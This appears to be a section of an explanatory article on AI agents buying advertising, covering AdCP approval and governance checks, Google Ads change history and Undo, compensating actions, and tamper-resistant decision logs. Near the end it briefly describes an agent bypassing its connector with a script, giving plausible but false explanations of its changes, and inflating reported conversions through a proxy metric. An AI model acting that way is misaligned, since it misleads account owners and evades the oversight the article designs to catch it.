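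No one without a product or service to promote seems to have measured what advertisers gain by removing approvals. The anonymous executive, who was no longer trying to sell an agent, said of its speed, "I don't know if it did it faster than a human."

A game at Digiday's May 2026 conference gives a small reason for caution about prices. Teams wrote prompts for buying agents, which negotiated for Netflix ads with a selling agent that asked for at least $30 per thousand impressions. The winning team told its agent to offer $35, so its $6,000 bought 171,428 impressions instead of the 200,000 it would have bought at $30. The higher offer may have been necessary to beat the other teams. A person chose the price, so requiring human approval of the deal probably wouldn't have lowered it.

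### How the Ad Context Protocol handles approval

The Ad Context Protocol (AdCP) is an open standard that lets AI agents buy advertising from many sellers. The trade association AgenticAdvertising.Org runs it, and the Prebid community maintains a reference version of the sellers' software. The protocol works on top of MCP, so an agent calls a tool such as `create_media_buy` much as it would call a tool in Google's connector.

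Creating a purchase can take from minutes to days because a person may have to approve it. In that case AdCP returns the status "pending" with a task number, and the buying agent checks back later. The wording of the status varies between products. One draft of Prebid's documentation for *create_media_buy* shows a $50,000 purchase with the status "pending_approval". Another draft uses "pending_activation" for a purchase that needs manual approval, but also for one that lacks its ads or starts next week. An agent that sees only "pending_activation" can't tell its user whether anyone still has to approve the purchase.

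The approval usually comes from the seller. Scope3's *Media buy* defines "pending_approval" as waiting for the publisher, and PPC Land's *Ad Context Protocol (AdCP) launches for advertising automation* describes manual approval as the publisher's choice. A publisher may check whether it has the ad space and wants the advertiser, but it has little reason to question a $500,000 order that should have been $50,000, so a "pending" status does not mean that anyone is protecting the advertiser's budget.

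The protocol has a separate mechanism for the buyer, still experimental in version 3.0, which resembles the graded authority described above. The buyer registers a plan with a total budget, dates and any other restrictions. A separate service, called a governance agent in AdCP, compares each purchase with the plan and approves it, denies it or sets conditions. AdCP also requires the seller to run its own check with this service before going ahead. This is useful because the seller's check still applies if a buying agent skips its own. But it protects the buyer only with sellers that support the experimental feature.

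A plan can set the largest amount an agent may move between sellers or channels without asking a person. If the buyer sets this to zero, every move needs approval. AdCP defines the limit as "per change", so under a $200 limit the agent could make all five moves from the earlier example without approval. The plan can also cap each seller's share of the budget. If the two campaigns in the example ran with different sellers, a 50% cap would block the third move, which takes campaign A to 59%.

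The plan's total budget works as a cumulative limit, but an agent can exceed it because AdCP counts money as committed when someone reports the result of a purchase, not when the service approves it. If a plan has $100,000 left and an agent requests two purchases of $80,000 within a few seconds, both could pass unless the service sets the money aside at approval. Buyers also need to know which mode the service runs in, because in advisory mode AdCP records a denial and the purchase goes ahead anyway.

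A cumulative limit also helps prevent duplicate purchases. Each request carries a unique key, so the seller recognises an order if the connection drops and the software sends it again. But if the agent plans the purchase again and sends a different order, AdCP (2026) treats it as a new purchase with a new key. An agent that has forgotten its first order could buy twice unless the remaining budget is too small to cover the second order.

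### Who pays for the mistake

The platform normally charges the account holder, even if an outside agent misunderstood what the user wanted. Google leaves it to users to check the suggestions its own assistant makes, so an advertiser who connects another company's agent probably can't expect more protection.

When an agency buys ads for a client, their contract decides who bears the loss from an agent's error. The likely outcome depends on the type of error. If the client orders $50,000 of ads and the agent buys $500,000, the agency will probably have to cover the extra $450,000. The anonymous executive expected to pay in such a case. If the agent spends exactly $50,000 on people who would have bought anyway, the client pays for all of it because the agent stayed within the order. Agencies therefore have a stronger financial reason to install spending limits than to question the agent's goal.

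The industry hasn't settled how much responsibility the technology companies should carry. At a meeting of AgenticAdvertising.Org in May 2026, the chief executive of the consultancy Ebiquity asked whether legal responsibility for a buying or selling agent's mistake lies with the company behind the model, whoever licenses or maintains the agent, or the exchange that connects the agents. One group at the meeting summed up its discussion as "An agent shouldn't evaluate its own work," Digiday reports.

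In a set of slides, the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz suggests that contracts divide liability according to control. The provider would be liable for the design of its software, and the customer for its own instructions and for overseeing the results. If a connector showed $45 on the approval card and sent $450, the provider would probably be liable under such a contract. An advertiser who told an agent to "move budget to what works" would probably bear the loss from the five moves.

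The slides also discuss when an agent's actions legally bind its user, and cite two factors, the authority the user gave the agent and whether there was a way to notice and correct errors. Written limits would help establish both. An agency could include the limits in its client contracts and state who pays for spending above them, but it would first have to tell its clients that an agent is buying the ads.

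## Google Ads change history and what can be undone

Spending limits keep a loss small and contracts decide who bears it, but neither reverses a bad change. The change history page in a Google Ads account lists past edits, many of which have an Undo button. Undoing an edit restores the earlier setting but often doesn't recover everything the advertiser lost.

### What Google records

The change history page covers the last two years, according to Google's *Review your account history*. It lists changes to settings including budgets, bids, keywords, ads, targeting and conversion actions. Users can filter the list by campaign, who made the change and which tool they used. The page shows the person's email address for edits made in Google's own interface. It may instead show "Google Ads API" or a tool's name for edits made through the programming interface (API), according to Google's *About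 change history*.

The change history page may omit certain account-level settings and edits that Google's representatives make during consultations. It also limits the detail it displays for each entry, so Google recommends keeping each change to fewer than 2,000 items. If an agent changes 5,000 bids at once, reviewers may not be able to see the full details in the entry.

Software reads a different record, the API's `change_event` table, which covers only the past 30 days. According to Google's *change_event*, its fields include the changed item, the time, the old and new values, the user's email address and the type of software used. A new entry can take up to three minutes to appear. Another table goes back 90 days but, according to Google's *Change Status*, shows only whether somebody added, changed or removed an item.

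The change history page in a Google Ads account covers two years and includes changes made in Google Ads Editor, a desktop program for bulk edits. The Google Ads API's `change_event` resource covers only 30 days and omits Editor changes. Vallaeys, in Search Engine Journal, wrongly applies those two limits to Google's change history as a whole. When Rabaute asked Google's API team about missing Editor changes, the team replied that the API doesn't return them (*change_event.client_type*, 2025). Google's documentation still listed a value for Editor in November 2026, but it is only a placeholder.

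The difference matters because an agent reads the account through the API. If a user asks on December 1 about a budget increase made on October 15, the agent may not find the old amount, although a person could quickly look it up on the page.

The API's table also has no category for labels or conversion actions. When Arguinzones (2025) asked about labels in *Can we get change events for labels added/removed in adGroups?*, Google's API team confirmed that the table may miss entries shown on the page. An agent that checks an account only through this table could overlook a changed conversion action.

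### What the Undo button restores

Google lets users undo most types of changes for 30 days. If one row in the change history contains several changes, the Undo button reverts all of them. If an agent changes 400 bids together and ten are wrong, undoing the change also reverts the 390 good ones. Smaller batches therefore make mistakes easier to repair. The button may be missing if somebody has since removed an item involved in the change, and the row then shows "Changes can't be undone".

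Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AdWords Adds An Undo Feature*, written when the button was new, warned that undoing a change does not undo its effects on the account. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, give a more exact test. They count an agent's action as fully restorable only if it meets three conditions:

- Somebody has recorded the earlier state in full.
- The agent, or the person it acts for, can write that state back without anyone else's help.
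- Nobody outside has seen the changed state, received it or acted on it.

A budget increase on a running campaign usually meets the first two conditions, since Google records the old amount and the user can enter it again. It fails the third as soon as Google spends money under the new budget. A change to a paused campaign can meet all three, which is another reason to let agents prepare drafts.

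| Action | What returns | What doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Raising a budget | The old budget | Money already spent under the higher one |
| Pausing a campaign | The campaign runs again | Sales missed during the pause |
| Changing a bid strategy | The old strategy and target | Results in the meantime, and perhaps some of what the bidding system had learned |
| Removing a campaign | Sometimes the campaign, otherwise a rebuilt copy | Missed sales, and the original's continuity if it has to be rebuilt |
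| Changing a conversion goal | The old goal | Money spent on the wrong people, and time to retrain the bidding |
| Spending money | Perhaps a refund or credit | The customers a better campaign would have reached |

Removal is the hardest change to plan for, because an advertiser may only find out whether Google offers Undo by checking the change history entry afterwards. The API's entries contain only the fields that changed, so the record of a removal probably doesn't include all the keywords and ads needed to rebuild the campaign. To stop a campaign, an agent should pause it rather than remove it. If someone wants the campaign removed, the connector can save a full copy first.

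*NaSh* (2025), which proposes undo functions for services that AI agents use, notes that cloud services have the same problem, since they may be able to undo an action but not the payment. In advertising, even a refund can't reverse the effect of people having seen the ads. Waghmare and Sufi treat a message deliberately sent to outsiders as irreversible, even if the sender can delete it. If an agent advertises a 40% discount by mistake, the shop may delete the ad within an hour, but customers may still ask for the discount the next day.

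### Learning again

A restored bid strategy may take time to work as it did before, because a change to automated bidding may start a learning period while Google's system adjusts. This can take up to about 50 conversions or three conversion cycles, according to Google's *Duration of the learning period for campaigns and what affects it*. A conversion cycle is the time from a click to a purchase or other conversion. Reaching 50 conversions takes half a week for a campaign with 100 a week and five weeks for one with ten a week.

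Google can show the "Learning" status when an advertiser creates a bid strategy or reactivates one. If an agent switches strategies and a person later switches back, each change may therefore start a learning period. The second could be shorter because Google can use earlier conversion data.

Google's statements about whether budget changes restart learning seem to conflict. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads Conversion Measurement Doc Updated With Timing & Data Sources* (2026) quotes a warning that Google added to a help page in July 2026. It says that automated bidding needs 7 to 14 days to learn, and that changes to budgets, targets or conversion goals during that time restart the period. Akabas's statement that steady campaigns need no new learning period is consistent with this only if the warning applies just to campaigns that are still learning. In that case, undoing a budget change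 on a steady campaign would not restart learning, but an agent that adjusts a new campaign's budget every day could keep it from ever finishing the learning period.

Meta's rules depend more on the type and size of the edit. Smartly, an advertising software company, lists changes to targeting, ad content and the optimisation goal as significant edits that make Meta's system learn again. An ad set paused for seven days or longer also has its learning reset when it is restarted, so the owner has a week to restart an ad set that an agent paused by mistake.

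According to a Meta help article cited in Jon Loomer's *New Ads and the Learning Phase*, adding an ad restarts learning, and the effect of a budget increase depends on its size. Loomer thinks the help article may be out of date. His *Should You Make Changes to Ads?* describes Meta as much more forgiving about budget increases than it used to be, and adds that Meta sometimes suggests an amount that won't restart learning.

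A wrong conversion goal takes the longest to repair. When advertisers switch from bidding for a cost per conversion to bidding for conversion value, Google has advised them to keep the old strategy for about three conversion cycles, or four weeks, while the system trains on the new values. If returning to an old goal also took four weeks, an advertiser who noticed the mistake after two weeks would recover six weeks after making it.

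### An undo that erases somebody else's change

Undoing a change automatically can cause a new error. Suppose an agent raises a campaign's daily budget from $100 to $200 at 9:00. At 11:00, a colleague discovers that the shop's checkout page is rejecting cards and cuts the budget to $20 until a developer fixes it. At 12:00, monitoring software finds no sales since the agent's change and restores the old budget of $100.

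The software was supposed to lower the budget, but it has raised it from $20 to $100 while customers still can't pay. It has also erased the colleague's decision.

The remedy is a conditional undo. When the agent changes a budget, the connector stores the old value ($100) and the new one ($200). Before undoing the change, it reads the current budget. If the budget is still $200, it restores $100. If the budget has since changed to $20, it leaves it alone and refers the decision to a person, showing all three amounts. A connector can make a similar check for stale data before applying an approved change.

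Waghmare and Sufi tested this idea on text files that an agent had edited and another writer had then changed. Restoring the saved file erased the later work in all eight tests. Restoring it only if nobody had changed it since the agent's edit preserved the later work in all eight, but left the agent's edit in place for a person to handle. A third method compared the versions and removed only the agent's edit. It worked in the four tests where the two edits were in separate paragraphs, and stopped for a person to decide in the four where they were on the same line.

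The result was the same with a database. When another edit had replaced the agent's value, a conditional undo left the newer value in place in both tests. These are a few hand-picked cases, and none had two writers acting at the same time. But they closely match the advertising example, and the check takes little extra work.

Comparing values misses some edits. The colleague might raise the budget to $300 and then decide to change it back to $200. The budget then matches the agent's value, although a person chose it. The connector should also check Google's record for later edits. It still needs to compare values, because that record can be three minutes late and the API's version omits changes made in Editor.

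Google's help page says Undo returns a change to its previous state. The page doesn't mention a check for later edits to the same setting, so anyone who shares an account should look at the current value before clicking Undo.

### Compensating actions and sagas

When an action's effects can't be erased, a new action may offset them. Programmers call this a compensating action. Examples include refunding a payment and cancelling a flight booking.

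The idea comes from databases, where a transaction groups several changes so that either all of them take effect or none does. This works badly for tasks that take hours, because a long transaction can hold up others who need the same data. In 1987, Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed the saga, which splits a long task into short transactions and gives each one a compensating action. *POLAR* (2026) describes how recent research has adapted the method to AI agents.

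*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that books a flight and a hotel, can't get a car, and so cancels the hotel and then the flight. In an advertising account, an agent might create a paused campaign, move $50 a day to it from an old campaign, and then fail to activate it. The compensating actions return the $50 a day to the old campaign and delete the paused one, but they can't recover any sales the old campaign missed in the meantime.

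The connector usually undoes changes in reverse order, because later changes often depend on earlier ones. If an agent creates a shared budget and then attaches three campaigns to it, the connector has to move the campaigns to other budgets before it removes the shared one.

### Systems that give agents an undo

In 2024, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley proposed GoEX, software that lets a language model act first and a person check the result afterwards. The person can undo the action where possible, and the software limits the potential damage where not. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents that keep information over long periods, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works.

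*Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026), one of the more complete newer systems, places a program between the agent and a remote database. Before each change, the program saves the rows the change will affect and records an action that would restore them. To roll back, it runs these actions in reverse order. It also gives the agent a description of the restored state, since an agent that isn't told about the rollback might repeat the change.

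Planarian added about 3% to the total time in a test with 50 database tasks, but an advertising connector would need its own compensating actions. Planarian assumes that nobody else changes the agent's part of the database. That assumption often fails in an advertising account that several people and Google's own software can edit.

Perera and colleagues' system, RAC, records each tool call and looks for another tool that reverses it. In one test, an agent had to book flights for three people, and the third booking always failed, so the agent had to cancel the first two. With RAC, it succeeded in two of three runs using Gemini 2.5 Flash, while an ordinary agent failed all three. With GPT-5.4, a stronger model, RAC failed all three as well. Three runs are too few to rank the models, but they show that recovery can fail.

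If a tool has no compensating action listed, Planarian rejects the request before it runs. RAC instead treats the tool as having no side effects, which its developers call a simplification. Planarian's approach is much safer for advertising, where a tool that starts a campaign may have no such action listed. A connector could send these requests to a person instead of rejecting them.

An agent may also not know whether a change went through. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on tasks where a service made a change but its confirmation got lost. The agents completed 83.5% of tasks when the confirmation arrived, but when it was lost, they recovered in only 46.7% of the tasks they had been able to complete. Agents that simply tried again duplicated the change in 53% of trials. The main tests used two small models, although commercial models also recovered less often than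 they completed tasks.

An advertising agent could create two campaigns but record only one. Undoing everything in its record would leave the other campaign in the account, so a connector should read the account itself before and after an undo.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a review that covers Planarian and similar systems, concludes that none of them removes the need to reconcile effects that have already reached outside services. In advertising, someone still has to compare the ad account, the bill and the shop's sales.

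### Why a log needs the reason

Google Ads change history can show that a budget rose from $100 to $150, but it has no field for the reason. Suppose an agent made that change twice, once for a weekend sale and once because a campaign's reported return looked good. The two entries would look almost the same, but on Monday the owner should reverse the first change and check whether the reported return was right before deciding whether to reverse the second.

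In Search Engine Journal, Vallaeys recommends a separate decision log that records the evidence for each change and what the agent chose not to do. The log also helps when the evidence turns out to be wrong. *Always-On Agents* suggests linking each outside effect to the records that justified it. Those links would let a shop that finds its website counted every purchase twice for a week in November search for every budget change that relied on that week's figures.

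An entry for one budget change might contain:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Change | November 14, 9:00: "Desk lamps" from $100 to $130 a day |
| Goal | Owner's words: "Sell more lamps, but only at a profit" |
| Measure used | Reported ROAS over the past 30 days |
| Evidence | $3,000 spent, $12,000 of credited sales, 420 lamps in stock, no holdout test |
| Rejected options | Taking money from "Floor lamps" (too few sales to judge); a new bid strategy (would restart learning) |
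| Approver | The owner, who clicked Apply at 8:58 |
| Reversal | Restore $100 if the budget is still $130 and nobody has edited it since; otherwise ask. Money spent will not return. |
| Review | November 28: compare lamp sales and profit in the shop's own records |

Separate fields for the goal and the measure let a reader see that the owner asked for profit and the agent used reported ROAS.

The connector should fill in the figures, because an agent may record them incorrectly. The agent can explain its choice in its own words, but a language model can produce a convincing reason that had little to do with what it did. The log should label this text as the agent's explanation and keep it separate from the evidence.

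The agent must not be able to edit the log, so the log can't be a file on the computer where the agent runs programs. The connector can send each entry to a server that accepts new entries but doesn't let the agent change or delete old ones. Someone other than the agent's operator, such as the company's finance team, should control that server. An agency could also send its clients a daily copy, which would make it hard for the agency to rewrite an entry after a dispute.

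As an independent check, software can compare Google's `change_event` record with the decision log every night and report any change missing from the log. This could reveal that an agent used a script to bypass its connector. The check works best if the agent has its own login, because Google otherwise records the agent's edits under the user's email address. Saving the `change_event` results each night also keeps the old values beyond the API's 30-day limit. A person still has to check for changes to conversion actions on the change history page.

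### When the reports improve

Somebody has to notice a mistake before they can undo it, and a wrong conversion goal can be hard to notice because it can make the reports look better. According to Google's *About conversion goals*, the conversion actions an advertiser marks as primary can steer the bidding and are also counted in the "Conversions" column. Changing these actions can therefore alter both the campaign and the figure people use to judge it.

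Suppose a shop spends $5,000 a month on a campaign and gets 100 purchases, so each conversion costs $50. An agent then makes newsletter sign-ups a primary conversion action too. The next month, the shop spends the same amount and gets 80 purchases and 400 sign-ups. The conversions column now shows 480 conversions, at about $10.42 each. The reported cost per conversion has fallen by 79%, even though the shop made a fifth fewer sales.

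A rule that automatically undoes any change that raises the cost per conversion would not undo this one. It could also undo the later correction, because the reported cost rises back toward $50 when someone finds the mistake and removes the sign-ups from the column. The five budget moves described earlier have the same problem, because moving the money back lowers the reported ROAS.

An automatic undo is therefore better suited to faults such as a sudden jump in spending. For a change based on a proxy, the review date in the log is more useful. On November 28, somebody compares the shop's own sales and profit with those from before the change, even if the dashboard looks excellent. If the lamps haven't earned more, the shop still has about two weeks to use Google's Undo button.
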